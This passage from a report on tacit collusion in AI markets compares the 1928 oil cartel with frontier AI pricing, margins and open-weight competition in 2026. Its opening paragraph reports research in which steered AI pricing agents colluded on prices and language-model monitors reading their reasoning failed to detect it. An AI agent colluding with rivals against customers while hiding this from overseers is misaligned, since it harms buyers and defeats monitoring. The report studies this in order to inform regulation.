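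The position paper has stronger evidence that collusion is hard to prove. Its researchers could push prices close to the competitive level or far above it by altering the DeepSeek model's internal activity while it worked. Seven language models then read the agents' written reasoning and could not tell which agents were colluding. An investigator with the same record might learn little from it. The paper therefore proposes that regulators test agents in simulated markets before companies may use them to make market decisions.

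One objection to forbidding software from watching rivals and following their prices is that executives may lawfully do both. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it so hard to sustain, and that AI agents remove this difficulty. This argument is persuasive for two or three copies of one model, but less so for markets with five sellers or several kinds of software, where Keppo and colleagues found much weaker coordination.

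The most important effect of delegation could be to help rivals reach a shared understanding without talking. Two copies of one model with similar instructions are likely to interpret a price the same way. Keppo and colleagues cite some evidence of this from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and others (2024), which found that pricing software raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. Software can also respond to a price cut within seconds.

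AI developers would presumably use their own models to set prices, and those models differ in training as well as size. Keppo and colleagues did not test models from rival developers against each other. Pricing games also don't show how these models would behave if a company let them decide how fast to develop the next model.

### Counting the actors in AI

If two players can often coordinate and five rarely can, the number of players in AI matters a great deal. That number depends on the layer of the industry and on which products count as substitutes.

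| Layer | Narrow count | Wider count |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Two: Anthropic and OpenAI | Five with Google, Meta and xAI; dozens with the Chinese developers |
| AI chips | One: Nvidia | Several with AMD, Google and Huawei |
| Cloud computing | Three: Amazon, Microsoft and Google | More with smaller and Chinese providers |
| States | Two: the United States and China | More with any state that could host or block a leading developer |

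For frontier models, the number of competing suppliers depends on what the buyer needs. A company that needs the best available system for difficult programming may have only two suppliers to choose from, while one that wants to summarise emails has dozens, many of which offer open-weight models. The same two developers could therefore avoid competing on the price of their most capable models while competing hard on everything else. Competition authorities are used to dividing industries this finely. The 62 mergers that Davies and his co-authors studied involved 456 separate markets, or about seven each.

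The predictions of their model of the Commission's decisions depend heavily on which suppliers are counted in the market. If the market contained only Anthropic and OpenAI, Parekh's revenue figures would give them shares of 54 and 46 per cent. In a merger case, those shares fall well within the range where the model predicts an objection to coordination. Adding other suppliers with $29 billion in revenue would reduce the shares to 45 and 39 per cent, which is still within that range because the threshold for the second firm is 35 per cent. If Google, Meta and the Chinese developers had much larger sales than that in the same market, the prediction would shift towards no objection. The model applies only where other conditions, such as high barriers to entry, also hold, and company-wide revenue is a crude substitute for sales in one market.

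Ownership links can reduce the number of separate players. In 15 of the markets in the merger study, some firms were linked, usually through shareholdings, and the Commission treated each linked group as one firm. A cloud provider and a developer in which it holds a large enough stake might likewise count as one player. Google already appears in three rows of the table, so adding up the rows would count it three times.

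The number of developers that must cooperate also depends on whether they are trying to keep prices high or slow development. Two leading developers could keep the price of their best models high as long as enough customers would not accept anything weaker. To slow development together, they would also need restraint from every developer able to overtake them during the pause. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so a one-year pause would require their developers to hold back too. That group would be larger than any that has reliably coordinated without talking in laboratory experiments.

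Among states there may be only two players, and competition law does not stop them from talking. In the Exeter experiment, pairs who could talk kept the price at 93.5 out of a possible 100. But the two students in each pair had identical costs and saw each other's price after every period, whereas neither government can easily see how fast the other's laboratories are working.

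## How the oil majors froze their market shares in 1928

In August 1928 the heads of three rival oil companies met secretly at Achnacarry Castle, in the Scottish Highlands, and agreed on terms to stop taking business from one another. Although this was explicit collusion, the case helps in judging tacit collusion because the companies left unusually full records of what it took to make their restraint last, even though they could talk freely.

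### From a price war to the castle

After the 1917 revolution, the Soviet government seized Russia's oilfields. The Anglo-Dutch company Shell wanted all Western companies to boycott Soviet oil, but Standard Oil of New York (later Mobil) bought it and sold it in India. Shell responded by cutting its prices there. The two companies then attacked each other's markets around the world, and their competitors had to cut prices to keep their customers. According to Tétreault's *As-Is Agreement*, more than a third of the world's production capacity was idle by 1928, and the price wars threatened American oil most because it was relatively expensive to produce.

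The three main participants at Achnacarry were Henri Deterding of Shell, Walter Teagle of Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon) and John Cadman of Anglo-Persian (later BP), whose majority shareholder was the British government. Cadman had already arranged with Shell to pool their business in India and parts of Africa. In February he had written to Teagle proposing a small clearing house for the highest matters of policy.

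The three companies completed their text in September. It became known as the As-Is Agreement because it kept the market as it was. Penn State's *The Prize, Chapter 14 Overview*, a course summary of Daniel Yergin's history of oil, states that the companies never signed it, while *Los acuerdos de Achnacarry* calls it signed. It was an explicit agreement either way. Its main principles were these:

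- Each company kept its 1928 share of each market, and as the market grew, its sales could grow in proportion.
- Companies let competitors use their existing facilities, and built new ones only when demand required it.
- Each market took its oil from the nearest source, with companies exchanging supplies to save on freight.
- Surplus oil in one region must not upset prices in another.

Under the first principle, the companies did not have to renegotiate their shares when a market grew. A company with 30 per cent of a market of 1,000 barrels a day could sell 300, and if the market grew to 1,500 it could sell 450. The limit on new facilities addressed a different problem, which was that a company with a half-empty refinery can profit by taking a rival's customers. The agreement left out the domestic US market, where it would have broken antitrust law.

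### One price from the Gulf of Mexico

Because fixed shares did not determine prices, the companies also used a pricing formula, often called Gulf Plus. Wherever the oil came from, its delivered price was the price at the US Gulf Coast plus a standard charge for freight from there.

Suppose oil costs $1.00 a barrel at the Gulf of Mexico, and shipping it to Italy costs 60 cents. Every seller in Italy charges $1.60. A company that ships from Iran for 30 cents still charges 60 cents for shipping and keeps the extra 30, which the trade called phantom freight. It also keeps whatever it saves by producing oil more cheaply than Texan wells do.

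Anyone with the US Gulf price and a freight table could work out the agreed price for any port. This ruled out the kind of misunderstanding that set off a price war in Farrell's example, and any lower quotation was plainly a defection. Tétreault emphasises that the formula also stopped low-cost producers from using their advantage to win market share. They therefore had little reason to expand cheap production in the Persian Gulf.

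Gulf Plus outlasted the agreements that the companies made to support it and, with some changes, survived the Second World War. By then, identical prices might have reflected a continuing agreement or simply a formula that every seller knew. The sellers in the Exeter experiment similarly kept their prices high after they could no longer talk. American prosecutors believed the agreement had continued. In the Department of Justice's *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel*, written for the National Security Council, they accused the American members of colluding on uniform bids to supply the US military abroad. They also claimed that at least three companies had overcharged a US aid agency by about $70 million over about three years.

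### Sharing the wells

Another agreement, signed on 31 July 1928, covered oil production in the Middle East. Shell, BP, Compagnie Française des Pétroles (CFP) and a group of American companies each took 23.75 per cent of what became the Iraq Petroleum Company, and the businessman Calouste Gulbenkian took the remaining 5 per cent. They promised not to seek oil separately within a line drawn in red around the former Ottoman Empire. *From the Jaws of Defeat* describes the area as, in effect, the entire Middle East except Iran and Kuwait.

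*Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime* (Fitzgerald, 1991) points out that the Red Line Agreement was a binding contract. Its signatories could ask a court to enforce it, which colluding firms can seldom do. The US State Department had campaigned for an "open door" to all companies in the region, yet it approved the agreement once American companies had a share.

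Joint ownership reduced the companies' need to monitor each other. A partner could not secretly develop a field in Iraq, and any extra production there would also benefit its competitors. Fitzgerald finds that the large companies valued the arrangement because it kept much of the region's oil in the ground. CFP had almost no oil elsewhere and wanted to develop Iraq quickly, but it lacked the money to do so alone.

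Similar ventures linked the whole industry. By the 1950s, seven companies dominated the international oil trade: Exxon, Mobil, Chevron, Texaco, Gulf, BP and Shell, known as the Seven Sisters. In 1952, a Senate committee published the FTC staff report on the international petroleum cartel, with some passages removed. The report found that the seven companies operated through "layers of jointly owned subsidiaries", and concluded that this degree of concentration made agreements on prices and production easier to reach and keep.

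Ronald Stoner, a director of Chevron, described the same effect in a 1946 memorandum reproduced in *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a report from a US Senate inquiry. He argued that Exxon could never get ahead of Shell because the two shared their overseas fields, so the more oil Exxon had from Venezuela, Iraq or Indonesia, the more Shell had too.

### Committees, accounts and petrol signs

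The companies revised the As-Is Agreement repeatedly during the 1930s, as its weaknesses became clear. Under a 1930 agreement for Europe, a company that sold more than its share had to transfer customers to the companies that had sold too little or, if that proved impossible, pay them the net proceeds at the end of the year. This removed a defector's gain without a price war. Stigler later judged this remedy the most effective.

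A new version in 1932 created supervisory committees in London and New York and a secretariat that collected statistics. Local managers ran the arrangements in each country and referred disputes upwards. The 1934 version also covered advertising budgets and the number and type of signs at petrol stations, since companies that cannot compete on price may compete in other ways. Some members resisted a proposal to let outside auditors check their sales, but by 1937 a revised draft called for monthly exchanges of trade figures and an independent auditor's certificate for each accounting period.

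All this machinery did not produce trust. Penn State reports chronic cheating and constant disputes over what the companies had agreed to.

### The oil they did not control

The members could divide their own sales but not stop others from selling. American exports supplied about a third of the oil used outside the United States. In 1928 and 1929, American companies tried to control these exports through an export association, which US law permitted. Its 17 members never controlled more than 45 per cent of the exports, and the association broke down in 1930 after one member blocked agreement on prices. In Britain, brokers bought cheap cargoes of American, Soviet and Romanian oil and sold them to independent retailers, whom the large companies called pirates.

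The cartel tried to bring in some of these outsiders. Its 1932 agreement allowed new members larger quotas than their 1928 sales justified. That December, the Evening Star's *Oil Production* (1932) reported that Romania had agreed with British, Dutch and American interests to limit production to 18,500 tons a day, but only for three months. Such deals rewarded companies for having expanded while the members held back. The 1932 agreement lasted only until 1934, when oversupply again forced a revision.

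Chevron posed a more lasting threat. It had not signed the Red Line Agreement, and it struck oil in Bahrain in 1932 and won a concession in Saudi Arabia the following year. Fitzgerald describes how Exxon, Mobil and Shell tried from 1934 to 1936 to buy Chevron out, because it had no distribution network in Asia and could enter those markets only by cutting prices. They first needed CFP to give up its legal right to a share of anything they bought. CFP had no Asian sales to protect, so they offered it cheaper Iraqi oil in return. The plan failed, and in 1936 Chevron found an outlet for its oil by forming a partnership with Texaco.

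By 1947 the partnership, Caltex, had tripled its market share. Its Saudi oil cost 33 cents a barrel to produce and could sell for as little as 90 cents, while the older companies charged at least $1.30. Exxon and Mobil responded by buying 40 per cent of the Saudi venture, Aramco, which broke the Red Line Agreement and infuriated the French. Stoner had urged Chevron to stay independent and sell to smaller American companies instead. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* describes how Exxon and Mobil also planned to stop Chevron and Texaco from using Aramco's oil to undercut them. They wanted Aramco to charge its owners much more than cost and divide the profit among them, so that none of them would have cheap oil to sell.

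At first, producer governments were weaker than the companies. When Iran nationalised BP's oilfields in 1951, the other large companies declined to market the oil, BP threatened to sue anyone who bought it, and Iranian production stopped. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait supplied Europe instead. After a coup in 1953, assisted by the US Central Intelligence Agency, the seven companies and CFP took over Iran's production as a consortium. The five American members later gave up one percentage point each to independent companies. When a senator suggested that this was "window dressing", an Exxon executive agreed.

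The companies could isolate one government while other countries kept producing oil, but they had less power once governments had alternatives and acted together. Italy's state company, ENI, offered Iran better terms in 1957, and in 1960 five producing countries founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). During the 1970s, governments took over most of the companies' Middle Eastern concessions. Tétreault notes that OPEC's members later tried to copy the cartel's method of protecting profits by controlling the market.

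### How well the cartel worked

Historians disagree about the results. Fitzgerald credits the As-Is system with eventually regulating 85 per cent of crude output and 90 per cent of product sales outside the United States. Penn State's summary of Yergin's account calls the attempt a failure, because the companies resumed their attacks on one another and too much oil came from outside the agreement. BP's historian, James Bamberg, found that the company had no protection from the collapse in prices during the Great Depression.

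These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the quotas could cover most sales on paper while prices still fell, and prices might have fallen further without them. The evidence that the agreements restrained capacity is stronger. Tétreault concludes that the 1928 agreements held back Middle Eastern oil until after the Second World War.

The Department of Justice claimed much more, telling the National Security Council that the cartel had existed continuously since 1928. It conceded that only "skeletal facts" were available and wanted a criminal investigation to find the rest. The Spectator's *Oil Accused* saw no very sinister plot in the 1952 report. No court settled the question. In January 1953, President Truman ended the criminal investigation on national security grounds and ordered a civil case instead, which the FTC says closed in 1968 without a trial.

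### How long other cartels last

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow surveyed studies of cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) and found that the average cartel lasted about five years. Many broke up within a year, but a sizeable proportion lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades. Cheating ended some of them, but newcomers and the difficulty of adjusting the terms to changing conditions were bigger problems, and the oil companies faced both.

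*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) found that modern international cartels were less likely to collapse if they had a scheme for compensating members, and more likely to collapse if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may partly be a symptom of a cartel that is already failing, and the evidence is incomplete because authorities never catch some cartels. Even so, the result suggests that tacit collusion may be hard to sustain, since rivals who don't talk can retaliate but can hardly arrange compensation or renegotiate their shares.

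### Oil and frontier AI compared

| | Oil from 1928 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Nearly uniform within each grade | Models differ in what they do well |
| Technical change | Slow | New models within months |
| Costs | Expensive wells, pipelines and refineries; cheap extra barrels | Expensive training and data centres; cheap extra answers |
| Shared ownership | Joint oilfields and sales companies | Stakes that chip makers and cloud providers hold in developers |
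| Capacity | More than a third idle | Still expanding |
| Visible to rivals | Shipments, and the sales figures that members exchanged | Published prices, but not sales or research |
| Outsiders | Independents, Soviet and Romanian exporters | Open-weight and low-cost developers |
| Form of restraint | Explicit agreement | No publicly known agreement on prices |

High fixed costs give both the oil and AI industries a reason to avoid price wars, because a seller that can serve one more customer cheaply may cut its price far below what it needs to recover its investment. The oil companies' joint ventures are a looser parallel to cloud providers' stakes in AI developers. Exxon and Shell drew oil from the same fields, so neither could expand there without helping the other. A cloud provider's stake gives it a share of the developer's profit and perhaps some information, but the developer can still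 improve its model at a rival's expense.

The differences in the product matter more. The oil companies could price every cargo with one formula because a barrel from Iran could replace a barrel from Texas. AI developers also publish prices per unit of text, but a lower price may simply reflect a weaker model, so nobody could tell from the price alone whether the seller had defected. Market shares would be no easier to freeze, because AI developers' sales are growing so fast that any base year would soon be out of date, whereas the oil companies used 1928 as their base year until the end of 1935.

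AI developers would also find it harder to avoid antitrust law. To avoid it, the oil companies left the American market out of their agreement and ran its central committee from London. Five of the leading AI developers are American and sell heavily at home, where using quotas, audits and compensation payments would be illegal.

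## Price and quality competition in frontier models

The oil companies left written quotas and audited sales figures. AI developers that colluded tacitly would leave nothing of the kind, so any evidence has to come from how their market behaves. Four patterns would suggest restraint:

- Prices rise together, or stay level while costs fall.
- Market shares barely move.
- Sellers hold back capacity although customers want more.
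- Developers sit on improvements they could already sell.

Each pattern can have an innocent explanation. For example, rivals may all raise prices because chips have become more expensive. Conversely, a price war would not rule out collusion, because colluding firms that cannot observe one another well sometimes need price wars to sustain it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic charged in 2026

Developers charge most business customers by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), the two companies announced the cuts between June and September. The table gives their main prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input is earlier text that the model rereads, such as the conversation so far.

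| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic Fable 5 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 |
| 26 June | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna (cut) | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol (cut for three months) | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
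| 1 September | Anthropic Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 |
| 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | Anthropic Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 29 September | OpenAI GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

OpenAI and Anthropic kept undercutting each other. OpenAI cut the price of its small model, Luna, by 80 per cent. Eleven days later, Anthropic made the low launch price of its mid-range model, Sonnet 5, permanent instead of raising it as planned. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 22 September the two companies released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found about as good as Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI had thus undercut Astra, its own flagship, within 26 days, which a company trying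 to keep prices high at the top of the market would be unlikely to do.

OpenAI's reported expectations also suggest competition, since colluding firms would expect their rivals to keep prices up. In June, Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts ahead of similar ones it expected from Anthropic.

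Prices for the most capable models looked more alike. All three of Astra's prices matched those Anthropic had set for Fable 5 in June. Tacit collusion could produce such a match, but so could OpenAI copying a price that customers accepted. Two days before Astra's release, however, Anthropic had cut its charge for cached input by 75 per cent. A coding job that rereads 10 million cached tokens, takes in 100,000 new ones and writes 50,000 therefore costs $13.50 with Astra and $6.00 with Fable 5.1, although their prices for new input and output are identical.

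Over a longer period, the price of OpenAI's best model has fallen and risen again. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) cite the drop from $10 per million input tokens for o3 to $1.25 for its successor GPT-5 in August 2025 as a sign of competition. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's Astra cost $10. Astra can do much more than GPT-5, so comparing their prices means little without adjusting for quality.

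### Prices adjusted for quality

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* adjusts prices for quality by combining per-token prices for language models used over the cloud with a quality score built from common benchmarks. Its price index fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to prices halving every year. Prices fell sharply in every segment it examined, including coding.

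PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a far steeper price drop, reported in Stanford's AI Index. The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. This figure tracks the price of a fixed, modest level of performance, which many developers soon learned to provide cheaply. A customer who always bought the best model would have saved much less.

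These figures use advertised prices. Vercel, whose platform passes customers' requests to many developers' models, has data on what customers spend. Woolf reports that their average cost per token fell by 57 per cent between April and October 2026. Some of that fall came from customers switching to developers with cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no developer changes its price. According to the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek's share of usage on the platform rose from 1 per cent in April to 17 per cent in May.

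### Why bills can rise while token prices fall

Suppose a model answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs one cent. A year later, the customer gives a similar question to an agent that searches, plans and checks its work, using 200,000 tokens at $5 per million. The price per token has halved, but the answer costs a dollar. The OECD warns that agents can raise token use by orders of magnitude, so the effective cost of using AI may rise. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* reports that the cost of completing a task is going up as developers replace flat subscriptions with usage-based charges. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that customers were complaining about their bills by June.

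The cost of a completed task is a better measure than token prices when looking for collusion, because a developer can raise it without changing its listed prices. It can release a model that writes more or lower the usage limit on a subscription. If several developers did this together, an index of token prices would not show it. However, they would struggle to coordinate, because a rival could not easily tell a wasteful model from a thorough one. Woolf saw no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic had offset their 2026 price cuts by making their models' answers worse.

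Larger bills also reflect heavier use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that a group of customers that spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier would now spend about $900.

Published prices also leave out private discounts. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Stigler expected private discounts to go to large buyers like these. If Anthropic gives them such discounts, those and OpenAI's reported discounts for businesses would make the market more competitive than the published prices suggest.

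### Changing leaders, shifting shares and scarce capacity

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how quickly rivals caught up with OpenAI. GPT-4 had a clear lead in September 2023, but a year later 14 companies had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare pairs of answers without seeing prices. The top model was expected to beat the second in only 52 per cent of comparisons and the fifth in 57 per cent. All of the top five had been released or updated in the previous three months, and OpenAI had released its latest version within a week of losing first place to Google.

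The lead in frontier models has kept changing. Goldstein and Salib count four companies with a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Woolf reports that in September 2026, Astra matched Fable 5.1 within two days, and Opus 5.5 surpassed Fable 5.1 before the month ended. Developers that had tacitly agreed to hold back improvements would not have released them so quickly. Anthropic did delay training a powerful new model, but it cited security concerns.

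Market shares have been just as unstable. Korinek and Vipra put the combined share of OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services built on OpenAI's models, at 69 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Among businesses, OpenAI's share of usage fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 25 per cent in 2025, while Anthropic reached 32 per cent and Google 20 per cent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Those figures appear to come from Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor. Axios cites separate data from Ramp, a business payments company, in which Anthropic first passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026.

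OpenAI then recovered some ground. In the third quarter, OpenAI's business revenue doubled, while Anthropic's total revenue growth slowed to 47 per cent from about 145 per cent the quarter before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, the blogger thezvi links this shift to customers' dislike of several Anthropic models and to the strength of Astra.

Anthropic has shown no sign of withholding capacity either. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, almost all for computing. In the third quarter it also spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. A company that wanted to keep supply scarce would have no reason to pay extra for more capacity.

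These commitments could make any future restraint in competition harder to sustain. According to thezvi, Anthropic must pay for much of this capacity whether or not it uses it. If demand falls short, Anthropic will be tempted to fill the unused capacity by taking its rivals' customers.

### Costs, margins and investors' money

Falling prices are weak evidence of competition when costs are falling too. A monopolist that loses 2 per cent of its sales for every 1 per cent it adds to its price always earns the most by charging twice its cost. If the cost of supplying a million tokens falls from $10 to $2, the monopolist cuts its price from $20 to $4. The price falls by 80 per cent, as it would under perfect competition, but customers still pay twice what the tokens cost to supply.

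Costs have clearly fallen. OpenAI attributed its July price cuts partly to efficiency gains, some of which came from GPT-5.6 improving the company's code. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less computing power to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflects this. The companies' profit margins are therefore more informative than the price cuts alone.

Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for servers, has improved greatly. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported a margin of minus 94 per cent in 2024, meaning that Anthropic spent $1.94 on servers for every dollar it earned, and investors covered the difference. PitchBook (2026) estimates that the margin had reached about 44 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis listed pricing power among Anthropic's strengths.

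The prospectus and its November amendment give more detail. The table's figures come from *Anthropic revised S-1* and *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (both Financial Express), CNN Chile and the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction. The adjusted margin excludes share-based payments and certain charges for donations.

| 2026 | Revenue | Computing cost as share of revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
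|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion | −12% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Margins fell in the quarter when OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices most, which is consistent with a price war, but Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to expensive short-term computing capacity. The operating loss also includes about $2 billion in donation charges. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also mentions higher costs.

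Even a high gross margin would not establish collusion, because developers must charge more than the cost of serving each answer to recover their training costs. Sacra cautions that Anthropic's computing figure includes more than the cost of serving customers, which makes the true gross margin uncertain. Collusion would be a better explanation if developers earned far more than their investment required, year after year, without attracting new competitors, which one profitable quarter would not show.

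The two leaders probably differ in how far investors still subsidise their customers. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion and still had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it has spent little of its investors' money. OpenAI has published less. The Decoder reported a plan under which OpenAI would lose $47 billion in 2028, and the Hindustan Times described the company's access to cheap computing capacity as an advantage in a price war. If investors are paying for OpenAI's discounts, prices could rise without any collusion when investors stop doing so.

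### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. If frontier AI were one, competition would eventually leave a single seller with nobody to collude with. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra considered this a serious possibility, despite the fierce competition they saw. Training a model is expensive and serving each customer is cheap, so the largest seller can spread its training costs over the most customers. They feared a repeat of digital platforms, where many firms lost money for years until a few survivors could raise prices. They also noted that users tend to stay with a familiar product.

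So far the market has become more competitive. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best quality available at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and developers typically held that position for only a few months. Programmers can now often switch models by changing a single setting. Dan Robinson, whose start-up Detail finds software bugs, told the Hindustan Times that he had moved 90 per cent of its work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and a Chinese model family.

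Korinek and Vipra were unsure whether investment needs or revenue would grow faster. Revenue has grown faster at Anthropic, where computing costs fell from 201 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 per cent a year later. Their most distinctive worry was that a developer with the best model could use it to build the next one faster, and so pull steadily further ahead. Anthropic now reports that Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code, and thezvi describes self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. But OpenAI matched Anthropic's best model within days in September, so any such effect has not yet produced a lasting lead.

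Goldstein and Salib argue that AI is not a natural monopoly because training costs are small relative to the size of the market. A cost of $1 billion is modest for a product that earns more than $10 billion a year. They also think that user data, which might favour the largest developer, matters much less now that models improve mainly by practising on problems with checkable answers. Korinek and Vipra had already judged user data a minor source of improvement. Customers also have different tastes, so one model is unlikely to suit everyone. These differences are less reassuring about collusion, since a customer attached to Claude's manner may accept a higher price.

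Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that even if the leading developers colluded, imitators would compete away the extra profit within months. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today could be matched for $125 million in two years. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing power for the leading models has roughly tripled each year. On those two trends, a developer that stays one year behind the leader pays about a ninth as much. It also gives up relatively little quality, because each further improvement takes a disproportionate increase in computing power. Goldstein and Salib think the chance to earn extra profit briefly may even encourage innovation.

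In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, the world economy produces $672 trillion a year and each of four AI companies earns $10 trillion in revenue. Competition keeps their margins at about 1 per cent, so together they make $400 billion in profit and most of the gains go elsewhere. If the four could sustain a margin of 30 per cent on the same revenue, they would make $12 trillion. Goldstein and Salib add that low profits for AI developers would not guarantee gains for ordinary people, because a supplier elsewhere in the chain might capture those gains.

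The OECD is less confident that competition will last, citing scarce chips, high entry costs and companies that own several stages of production. Imitation could also slow if the leaders keep their best models private or improve them faster than others can copy them. The most capable models already sell at a large premium. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4. How long Anthropic and OpenAI could keep such a premium by holding back from competing with each other depends on how closely other developers follow them.

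## Open-weight models and low-cost entrants

Anthropic and OpenAI could both keep their prices high and still lose customers to a developer whose model was nearly as good and much cheaper. The oil majors faced the same problem with Soviet oil and with oil from Chevron's Saudi wells. In AI, the cheap supply comes mainly from Chinese developers of open-weight models, which any firm with enough chips can run.

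### What it costs to get in

A barrier to entry is anything that lets established firms earn high profits without drawing in newcomers. A newcomer weighs the cost of entering against the profit it expects once the incumbents have responded. If a model costs $1 billion to train and would earn $50 million a month, its developer must stay ahead of imitators for 20 months to recover the training cost. A developer that spends $5 million and earns $1 million a month can break even in five months.

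The OECD finds barriers to entry at every layer of the industry, with the highest in the chips and cloud computing that models depend on. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, and three companies had 74 per cent of cloud computing. Model developers face large training costs that they cannot recover if the model fails. Companies that sell finished applications need customers to give up products they already use.

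Newcomers have still entered the market for models. Goldstein and Salib note that in 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the newly invented design behind today's language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. Developers willing to stay slightly behind the leaders pay far less. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 for just over $5 million, while the older and weaker GPT-4 had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that once the research exists, others can repeat the result for about $5 million.

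Later models show a similar difference in computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with little more than a hundredth of the computing power that xAI used for Grok 4 six months earlier, though it calls its estimate for Grok 4 speculative. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's capability index, at 148 and 147.

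### The suppliers and their prices

In late 2026 the main suppliers of open-weight models are Zhipu (also called Z.ai) with GLM-5.3, Moonshot with Kimi K3, DeepSeek with V4, and Alibaba with its Qwen family. Western companies including Mistral, Google and OpenAI also publish weights, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on Epoch's index, 11 points below Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) compares two of these developers' models with older Claude models of roughly similar ability. Its task prices cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

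| Open model | Closed model | 100-million-token run, open / closed | Average task, open / closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | $46 / $85 | $6.12 / $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.5 | $1.19 / $85 | $0.28 / $12.50 |

In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60 per cent of the tokens that American users requested through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Their share of spending was smaller, because Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If every closed model cost that much more, open-weight models would receive only about 5 per cent of spending. However, OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that run open models on their own machines.

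Some large companies use open-weight models. Airbnb uses Qwen for customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

### The most that leaders can charge

Suppliers of open-weight models and low-cost entrants form the competitive fringe, which limits what even perfectly coordinated leaders can charge. If an open model can do a task at price c, and a customer would pay Δ more for a frontier model's better result, the customer will buy the frontier model at price p only if p ≤ c + Δ.

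Suppose c is $6, close to AISI's figure for GLM-5.2, and the frontier model saves 15 minutes of corrections by a programmer who earns $60 an hour, so Δ is $15. The leaders can then charge at most $21. Suppose also that each task costs them $8 to serve, and that the customer would pay up to $100 for the open model's work if there were no alternative.

| | Δ | Highest price | Leaders' margin |
|---|---|---|---|
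| No open model exists | $15 | $115 | $107 |
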